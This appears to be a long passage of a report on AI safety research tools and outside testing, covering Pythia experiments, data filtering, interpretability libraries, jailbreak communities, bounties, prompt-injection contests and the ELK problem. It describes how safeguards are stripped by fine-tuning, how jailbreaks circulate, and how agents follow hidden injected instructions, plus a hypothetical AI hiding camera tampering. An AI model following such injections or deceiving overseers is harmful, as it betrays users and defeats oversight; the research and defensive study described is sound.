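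To test this, the researchers took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence. They gave the model the first 32 and counted the sequence as memorised if it produced the next 32 exactly. They then went through the sequences in training order, in groups of 512, and counted the memorised ones in each group. If memorisation is equally likely at every point in training, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of finding n memorised sequences in a group is then

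P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

where λ is the average number per group. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average. Suppose the average is 4. If the rate is constant, the variance is also 4. If the rate is 2 in the first half of training and 6 in the second, the average is still 4, but the variance rises to 8. A trend in memorisation would therefore make the counts more spread out than a single Poisson distribution allows.

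The counts for the 12-billion-parameter models fitted a Poisson distribution very well, so the order of the text made little difference. The comparison does not take into account the order of the groups and can detect a trend only through the extra spread it causes in the counts, so it could have missed a weak trend. Biderman and colleagues concluded that changing where sensitive text appears in the training data would not protect it, but they still suggested putting it at the beginning so that developers can notice the problem before paying for the whole training run.

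Researchers can also use the checkpoints to find out when a model memorised a particular sequence. If the model was trained on it at step 60,500, they can compare the checkpoints from steps 60,000 and 61,000. If the earlier checkpoint can already complete the sequence, the text must be easy to guess or have appeared elsewhere in the data. Later checkpoints show whether the model forgets it.

### Changing the data and counting words

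In another experiment, the team changed part of the training data to measure its effect on gender bias. They took four Pythia models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The original models served as the control, so the researchers could attribute a change in bias to the pronouns, which they could not have done by comparing models trained on unrelated datasets.

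The altered models were less likely to match pronouns to stereotypical occupations. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite, so a developer who wanted neutral answers from it would need to alter less of the text. Bias also fell at every model size on a second test, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the researchers were unsure how reliable the test was. The models' general ability to understand text barely declined.

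The third experiment tested whether models do better on numbers that appear more often in their training text. The researchers showed the models four worked examples, then asked them to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by another from 1 to 50. They compared accuracy on the 10% of numbers that were most common in the training text so far with accuracy on the rarest 10%. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

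| Training step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The small models were only slightly more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones, mainly because they could hardly multiply at all. The large models learned to multiply common numbers long before rare ones. Biderman and colleagues describe a sharp change after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to show a link between frequency and accuracy. On this task, however, the gap between common and rare numbers was already growing by step 39,000. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

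### Outside use and the move to other models

EleutherAI reports that people have downloaded its models over 100 million times. This suggests that the models are popular, but not how many studies relied on them, since one user can download a model many times. The number of papers from the group has grown from 28 in early 2023, by its own count, to more than 200.

Two papers cited Pythia within a week of its first release in December 2022. EleutherAI and its partners used it for the tuned lens, and Cunningham and colleagues used it for their sparse autoencoders. Others applied it to less familiar subjects. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, studied the topology of language models.

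Much of the later work by fellowship scholars and forum authors, including most of the model organisms, used Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma instead. Pythia would have been a poor fit for these experiments because EleutherAI trained it only to continue text, not to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse. The newer models are also more capable, and some are much larger. The Qwen model that Neel Nanda used to test the Jacobian lens has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Pythia.

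Meta, Google and Alibaba generally release finished weights without the training text or checkpoints, so outsiders cannot repeat any of the three Pythia experiments on their models. For example, they cannot count how often a particular number appears in Llama's training data, or retrain Gemma on an altered version of the last 7% of its training data. Several developers mention filtering harmful text out of their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that none gives precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Fine-tuning these models into model organisms restores only some control, because researchers still don't know what the models had learned beforehand.

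Exceptions include OLMo, whose training data is public. EleutherAI also still works on open training data, and in June 2025 it announced the first version of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. It still lists Pythia among its current projects. Some of its work still depends on volunteers. In August 2025 it ran a summer research programme at short notice and with no budget, and in May 2026 it was organising a second.

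### The dispute over open release

The most serious objection to releasing a model is that nobody can take it back. People can copy the weights, remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model, and use it without supervision. A public copy of a leading model might also help other developers catch up, which could speed up the technology that alignment researchers are trying to make safe. Leahy had already faced this problem in 2019, when he trained a copy of GPT-2. He decided not to release it after other safety researchers persuaded him that doing so would set a bad precedent.

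EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends the plan to copy GPT-3. It argues that safety researchers need the weights of large models, because interpretability work is impossible without them and some abilities appear only at larger sizes. It also argues that, because GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, similar models were safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

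EleutherAI also thought secrecy would achieve little. The GPT-3 paper had shown that building such a model was mostly a matter of money, and companies in several countries had already built their own. The group estimated that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. On disinformation, it compared language models to Photoshop and argued that society should study and prepare for attacks instead of restricting the tool. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy similarly argued that a release would mainly give academics and others with few resources something to study.

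The research argument has held up well, since many tools have been developed or tested on these models. The other arguments are weaker. EleutherAI gave no data for either of its 99% estimates. If well-funded actors can build their own models anyway, a public release makes the most difference to people with little money, who include both independent researchers and small-scale criminals. And the absence of a catastrophe from GPT-3 is little evidence that more capable models are safe. EleutherAI accepted this last point and said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what it might be capable of.

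By 2025 the concern was more specific. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. They also cite estimates that open-weight models tend to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

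Developers usually add safeguards after a model's main training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently remove them. The researchers, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Biderman's idea that a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous material.

The researchers used a public test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from scientific documents on the same subjects. The simplest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a more selective version, which the researchers used for part of the data, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Running it took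 less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. All had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. Someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the biology test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

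On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the filtering caused no visible loss of general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models protected by the best existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

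The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could run it could easily continue for longer. They think a real attacker would have more trouble finding good training text, since the test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. How much text an attacker would need is still unknown.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a helpful abstract together.

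Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model easier to manipulate in some ways. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested only fairly small models without chat training, and say that stronger attacks would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge. EleutherAI now lists safeguards that survive retraining among its main areas of work, and runs a programme on the subject with FAR AI.

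## Open-source interpretability libraries

A downloaded model includes all of its parameters, but the code that normally runs it returns only the final logits and discards the activations it computes along the way. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, provides access to these activations through hooks. A hook is a small function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and can save or change that layer's output.

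These hooks are awkward to use. They attach to whole layers, so the steps inside a layer are hard to reach, and a hook left in the model by mistake alters later experiments. The same layer also has different names in different models. Neel Nanda ran into these problems after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. He writes in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that there was excellent public software for training and using models, but very little for studying their internals. He wrote TransformerLens for this purpose, and modelled its main features on Garcon, a tool that Anthropic used internally.

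### From loading a model to changing it

TransformerLens first puts a model into a standard form. Until 2026, it did this by copying the model's downloaded parameters into the library's own version of a transformer. Code written for one model usually ran on another once the researcher changed the model's name.

Nanda demonstrates this with induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text by looking up what followed the current token last time. The notebook gives GPT-2 Small a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measures how much each head attends to the token 49 places back, which followed the current token's earlier copy. One head scores extremely high. Nanda then loads DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, and runs the same search.

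Every intermediate value in the standard form has a name, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` for the residual stream as it enters the first layer. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model and stores all the named activations. The command `run_with_hooks` runs the model with a researcher's function attached to a named point. The function receives the activation and returns a replacement, which the model uses for the rest of the run. The library then removes the function.

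In the notebook's simplest example, such a function disables one attention head in the first layer by setting its values to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rises from 4.00 to 5.45 on a sample sentence. This means the probability it gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about four on average.

### Patching a sentence about Alice and Bob

The same two commands are enough for activation patching. The example needs two prompts that differ in one word:

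- Clean: "After Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle of milk to"
- Corrupted: "After Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a bottle of milk to"

The first should end with "Alice" and the second with "Bob". The researcher measures the difference between the two logits at the last token:

D = logit(Alice) − logit(Bob)

D should be positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt. At one layer and one token position, a hook replaces the residual-stream vector with the stored one. The share of the original answer that this recovers is

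R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

An R of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an R of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

The TransformerLens notebook runs this experiment on GPT-2 Small with the names John and Mary. D was 4.276 for the clean prompt and −2.738 for the corrupted one, so a patch that raised D to the midpoint, 0.769, would score 0.5. Testing every position at all 12 layers takes about 200 runs.

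At the input to the first layer, only the position of the name before "gave" matters, because that name is the only word that differs between the two prompts. Replacing its vector there turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. The information stays at that position until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model uses it to choose a name. The experiment shows where the information is at each layer, but not how the heads determine which name to pass on.

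The notebook also shows why the raw value of D can mislead. By default, TransformerLens merges some of GPT-2's constants into neighbouring parameters, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged but reveals a fixed bias towards common tokens. This bias gives "John" about 1.3 logits more than "Mary" in any sentence, making it about 3.7 times as likely, other things being equal. The bias cancels out of R because it is the same in all three runs, but someone who looked only at D for the clean prompt would overestimate how much the sentence affected the prediction.

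### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens does a similar job for sparse autoencoders. Researchers can use it to train an autoencoder, or to download a trained one and see which features are active in a model. Joseph Bloom, who maintained TransformerLens after Nanda, started SAELens. A copy of the code on GitHub is called "mats_sae_training", so the project probably began at MATS. The documentation lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as authors, and includes tutorials on reading features with the logit lens and training autoencoders on synthetic data.

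Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features without writing code. A feature's page shows text that activates it, and users can strengthen or suppress some features to see how the model's output changes. Johnny Lin originally built the site as a game in which players explained what parts of a model responded to. Neuronpedia reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game addressed only one narrow research question, so in early 2024 Lin closed it and, with Bloom's guidance, turned the site into a service for researchers.

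*Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a page on the charitable funding website Manifund, thanks the project's first donors, who gave through the site. The Long Term Future Fund also paid for a year of work.

### A university service and a laboratory fellowship

Other widely used tools came from institutions. A team led from Northeastern University built NNsight, which leaves a model's original code in place and adds the researcher's changes while the model runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code in NNsight and six with ordinary PyTorch hooks.

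NNsight records an experiment as a list of operations, which the user can run locally or send to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) by adding `remote=True`. NDIF keeps large models loaded, and many users share each copy but can't permanently change it. The team designed it for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which few independent researchers could run themselves. In their tests, patching through NDIF was faster than on their own computers for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

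The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for NDIF. Open Philanthropy also supported several members of the team, and one had a grant through Manifund, so the project shared some funders with independent researchers. An NDIF guide offers free access keys and describes all the hosted models as open to the public. But according to another NDIF page, only people with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the NSF-funded computers, which would exclude many independent researchers.

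Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the circuit-tracer library with two mentors through Anthropic's fellowship, according to the laboratory's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library, released in May 2025, uses transcoders to draw an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. Decode Research added it to its website, Neuronpedia. The transcoders for Google's Gemma model came from the GemmaScope project.

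Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, shows how users can test such a graph. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seems to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed those for "Texas", it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin calls the first two results strong evidence for the proposed steps, though not proof. All three results come from a single prompt, so they are little help in estimating how often such graphs are right.

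This work also depended on cooperation between organisations. Four teams shared the task of comparing eleven transcoder designs in a project involving Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode Research and the start-up Goodfire. Independent researchers built some of the most popular tools, but laboratories and universities supplied much of the method, the trained components and the computing power.

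### Who uses them

TransformerLens has the best evidence of use. In a comment on a Manifund funding request from 2025, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali says that over 500 public code repositories depend on it. He names Meta's research group and the non-profits Redwood Research and METR among their creators. The comment was an appeal for donations, and the repositories could range from major studies to abandoned exercises.

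Callum McDougall says that TransformerLens, the independent tool, was invaluable in creating ARENA, a course that trains people for technical alignment work. He also wrote a tutorial for the course on NNsight, the university tool, so its students encounter both.

TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists papers that used the library, including a study by Nanda and others of how small networks suddenly learn to generalise, a spotlight paper at ICLR 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's methods, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool. NDIF claims that more than 110 published papers have used its service or NNsight, but this count includes work that researchers ran on their own machines.

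The public figures for SAELens are weaker evidence. Decode Research's GitHub page shows about 1,000 stars for it, though a star is only a bookmark. SAELens also lists 58 contributors, which suggests that the project no longer depends on its founder alone.

### When the rebuilt model differs from the original

TransformerLens rebuilt each model in a consistent layout for researchers, but any mistake in the copy could affect their results. When Bryce Meyer became the main maintainer in 2024, he found that one of the two main problems with adding models was getting the library's logits to match those from Hugging Face, the standard source of open models. His *TransformerLens 2.0* proposed requiring contributors to show that the logits matched. The library's later *Releases* notes record a correction to how it handled token order in Llama models.

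Rebuilding models was also slow because each new design needed its own implementation, and requests for unsupported models piled up. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original Hugging Face code and adds standard names and hooks around it. It supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. An automated test checks each new adapter's output against the original model's.

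A change at Hugging Face can break an experiment that uses NNsight. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes one such update. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had returned their activations inside a package of outputs, but after the update they returned the activations directly. Code that still took the first item could then get the activations for only the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the update caused unnoticed bugs in many experiments.

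Clément Dumas, who lists MATS and two French universities as affiliations, wrote nnterp to guard against this. It lets NNsight users refer to layers by the same names across more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it also checks that the activations have the right shape and that changing them affects the output. These checks caught the Hugging Face problem on the first day, but Dumas warns that they do not guarantee correct results.

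Moving to TransformerLens 3.0 can also change results. According to its migration guide, the new version no longer merges constants into neighbouring parameters by default. Anyone repeating an old analysis that relies on this merging must turn on a compatibility mode. Without it, the model makes the same predictions, but some of the internal numbers differ from those in the original study.

### A few people keep the software working

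The main maintainers of TransformerLens have been Nanda, Bloom, Meyer and Jonah Larson. Meyer, a software engineer, took over part-time at Bloom's request. In his first month, he and about 20 contributors cleared a backlog of roughly 30 proposed changes, many of them long-delayed. Nanda later funded two months of Meyer's work and disclosed that his own projects would benefit.

Meyer had funding to develop the library until the end of 2025, but then needed to step back. Larson, another software engineer, became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished version 3.0. The library survived these handovers because each maintainer found a successor, but its users would have had little protection otherwise. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapters for new models, which could reduce the specialist work required.

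The other projects have also been active recently. SAELens reorganised its training code in version 6. Neuronpedia is now open source, runs on its own software for reading and changing activations, and hosts methods from other groups soon after they appear. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* records changes to NNsight and NDIF in May 2026. Changes to circuit-tracer in August 2025 improved its memory use and added support for more kinds of transcoder.

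### Research on the models that are easiest to study

Convenient software may also influence which questions people ask. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Better open models were already available. They suspect engineering difficulties were part of the reason, but they were also presenting a service meant to remove those difficulties. Their survey cannot be used to separate the effect of software from the effects of computing costs or a preference for simpler models.

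TransformerLens made small models especially easy to use. Nanda included a set of models with one to four layers that he had trained for interpretability. An early version of the library could not split a larger model across several processors. Later versions could, but 3.0 launched without a replacement for that option, and Larson planned to add one within about three months. Studying features and circuits also requires someone to train a dictionary or transcoder for each model first. Neuronpedia's circuit graphs covered only Gemma 2 2B until Anthropic Fellows supplied transcoders for Qwen3 4B, and prompts for the new model were limited to 64 tokens.

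## Jailbreak communities as unpaid testers of deployed chatbots

Outsiders can test a commercial chatbot by typing into it, even if its developer keeps the weights private, which rules out interpretability libraries. This takes an account but no programming or special hardware. Many testers look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a chatbot do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers came to use a few people's collections as reference material.

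### Who takes part and why

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews added little. Almost all the interviewees were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to take part.

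The interviewees included research scientists, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Although some worked for Microsoft, Google or the data company Scale AI, most tested chatbots in their own time. They met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where one invitation-only group admitted only professional red-teamers, people whose job is to find systems' weaknesses by making them misbehave. One interviewee thought the active core on Twitter was at most a dozen people.

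Most of the people Inie and colleagues studied jailbroke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems openly, and one wanted to show that safeguards fail as soon as someone clever attacks them. Others hoped to find work in the field, and many mentioned the social credit they got for a good post. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers for these motives because they wanted to map their range, not measure how common each was.

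The researchers describe the activity as non-malicious, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from what the interviewees said about themselves, and people with criminal aims are less likely to post openly or agree to an interview. Their definition of red-teaming also excludes malicious attacks.

### What the communities posted

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags.

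The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 over 250 days. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similar prompts. About nine in ten groups were small and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average, perhaps because users pass on and adapt prompts that work. One of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days.

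Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, over three quarters appeared on other websites. Some Discord users, who were not trying to help developers, asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer who watched only public sites would have learned of it months late.

Both studies describe early chatbots. On the one website that recorded which model a jailbreak was for, 90% were for GPT-3.5, so the studies provide little evidence of how easily current models fail. People who share jailbreaks openly with a community are also not necessarily well-intentioned hobbyists. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined a recurring thread on the message board 4chan where people make fake intimate images of others without their consent, and found that its users prominently discuss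 jailbroken general-purpose models.

### From a finding to a safeguard

A jailbreak improves a chatbot only if somebody finds and shares it and if the developer notices it and fixes the weakness. Ideally, somebody then adds it to a test set or training data so that later models don't fail the same way.

Developers do not always respond to reports of jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT, the website with the most jailbreaks in their data. FlowGPT's security team began an investigation, but LMSYS was the only developer that had acknowledged the report by the time the researchers submitted their paper. OpenAI seems to have added a safeguard, because 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time in the version of ChatGPT from 6 November 2023, although the safeguard was easy to get around. OpenAI had not disclosed any such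 safeguard, so it is unclear whether the report contributed to it.

Shen's team built a test set of 107,250 items by combining 55 of the community's prompts with 390 questions that a chatbot should refuse and asking each combination five times. They used it to compare six models, and planned to share their code and an anonymised dataset with other researchers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much faster response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a hacker. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended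 access for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The people who found this bypass worked for a large company that partners with Anthropic, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic treats reports from volunteers. But any jailbreak could lead to the same dispute over how serious it is. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow finding. It later reported that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious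 interest in playing down the finding, and the industry had no agreed severity scale that could have settled the dispute.

The company has since drafted such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
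- how easily other people could obtain it

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* describes severity levels from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft framework and opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for developers.

### Bounties and public competitions

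A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws to the developer. Anthropic began with an invitation-only programme, then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000. The current programme is also meant to be a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological risks since its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. In July 2026, the company made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement.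 A forum user with no record in the field may therefore struggle to get in.

Reporting ordinary software flaws can pay more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports new rates that OpenAI announced that November for its security programme, which is separate from its programme for biological risks.

Public competitions are open to more people and, unlike contests for research ideas, reward attacks that judges can check against fixed criteria. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one in which participants had to get past Anthropic's classifiers on eight levels. Four teams succeeded, one of them with a single universal jailbreak.

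The security company Gray Swan hosts competitions to attack AI models on its website, the Gray Swan Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest there, which offered cash prizes and added participants' attacks to public benchmarks and live rankings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier laboratories. It tested whether AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, would follow harmful instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

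| | Anthropic's challenge | Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 339 | 464 |
| Attempts | Over 300,000 chats | About 272,000 |
| Successes | 4 teams passed all levels | 8,648 attacks |
| Prize money | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | $162 | $86 |

The last row shows how much even the paid competitions depend on unpaid or poorly paid work. Anthropic's challenge paid only the four winning teams.

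Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. Successes kept rising at the same pace as attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

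The team compiled a test set of 2,679 attacks from these successes. They plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

### What outside testers add

Outsiders can spend more time on a model than its developer can before launch. Anthropic says its own teams, governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release. Yet the government had Amazon's report within three days of the launch. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme, claims it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model when one made headlines.

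The variety of participants is a better argument for open testing than their number, which probably matters less than it seems. Most accounts in Shen's data posted a single jailbreak, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results of the Gray Swan contest. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which users with no specialist training could also jailbreak chatbots. A developer's security staff may not think of everything such users would try.

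People who test for fun or attention also choose their own targets, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Several interviewees doubted that offensive language, which got much of the press coverage, was the most harmful thing a chatbot could produce. Testers who want publicity also have a reason to make big claims. Within days of Fable 5's release, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not defeat its classifiers. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so readers could not tell who was right.

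Paying testers also causes problems. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the open-source software project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many written with AI. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for a demonstration that its staff can reproduce.

Unpaid testers also have no employer to look after their mental health. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teamers to content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but finds little research on red-teamers themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and a routine for stepping out of the attacker's role after each session. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports what red-teamers in companies and universities said about how their organisations protect their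 mental health, a question that hardly applies to someone working alone for a forum.

### Public or private disclosure

The most serious objection to posting a jailbreak is that anyone can use it until the developer fixes the problem, which may take months. One of Inie's interviewees received a complaint that his posts were turning jailbreaking into "a new passion". Another argued for telling people about attacks that have no fix, because some products are too risky to build while those attacks still work. That is a good reason to disclose that a weakness exists, but a much weaker reason to publish a prompt that exploits it.

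In ordinary computer security, the usual compromise is to tell the developer about a flaw before publishing it. This requires testers to trust the developer, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains why they might not. Companies claimed to support independent research but did not say clearly what testing their rules allowed, and a tester who guessed wrong could lose the account needed for further work. Some researchers preferred Meta's Llama because they could test it on their own computers, where nobody could cut off their access. The paper's proposed safe harbour would protect good-faith testers, whether or not they belong to a company's researcher access scheme.

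Private programmes can also keep too much secret. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) reports that the programme's non-disclosure agreement covered participants' prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. This keeps dangerous material from spreading, but other developers can't learn from the findings and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI fixed the problems they describe.

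Dziemian and colleagues found a better balance. They gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They published the testing software but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's Qwen and failed on every closed model. Other researchers can use the software to test their own attacks and can ask the team to run the full benchmark for them.

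## Prize contests and hackathons

Several contests have paid strangers for ideas about how to align AI. These ideas are harder to judge than entries in competitions to break a chatbot's safeguards, where an attack either works or doesn't.

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano ran the first round of an early contest, the AI Alignment Prize, in November and December 2017. According to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, they received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped. They had planned to give away $5,000 but paid six winners a total of $15,000, and opened a second round. Four years later, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that offered much larger prizes for progress on a single problem.

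### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem it calls ELK with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a building full of sensors and traps. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a video they would approve of.

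Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering internally. The problem is how to train the AI to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope that it stays truthful in hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and in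 those cases people cannot supply the right answer for training.

### A game between builder and breaker

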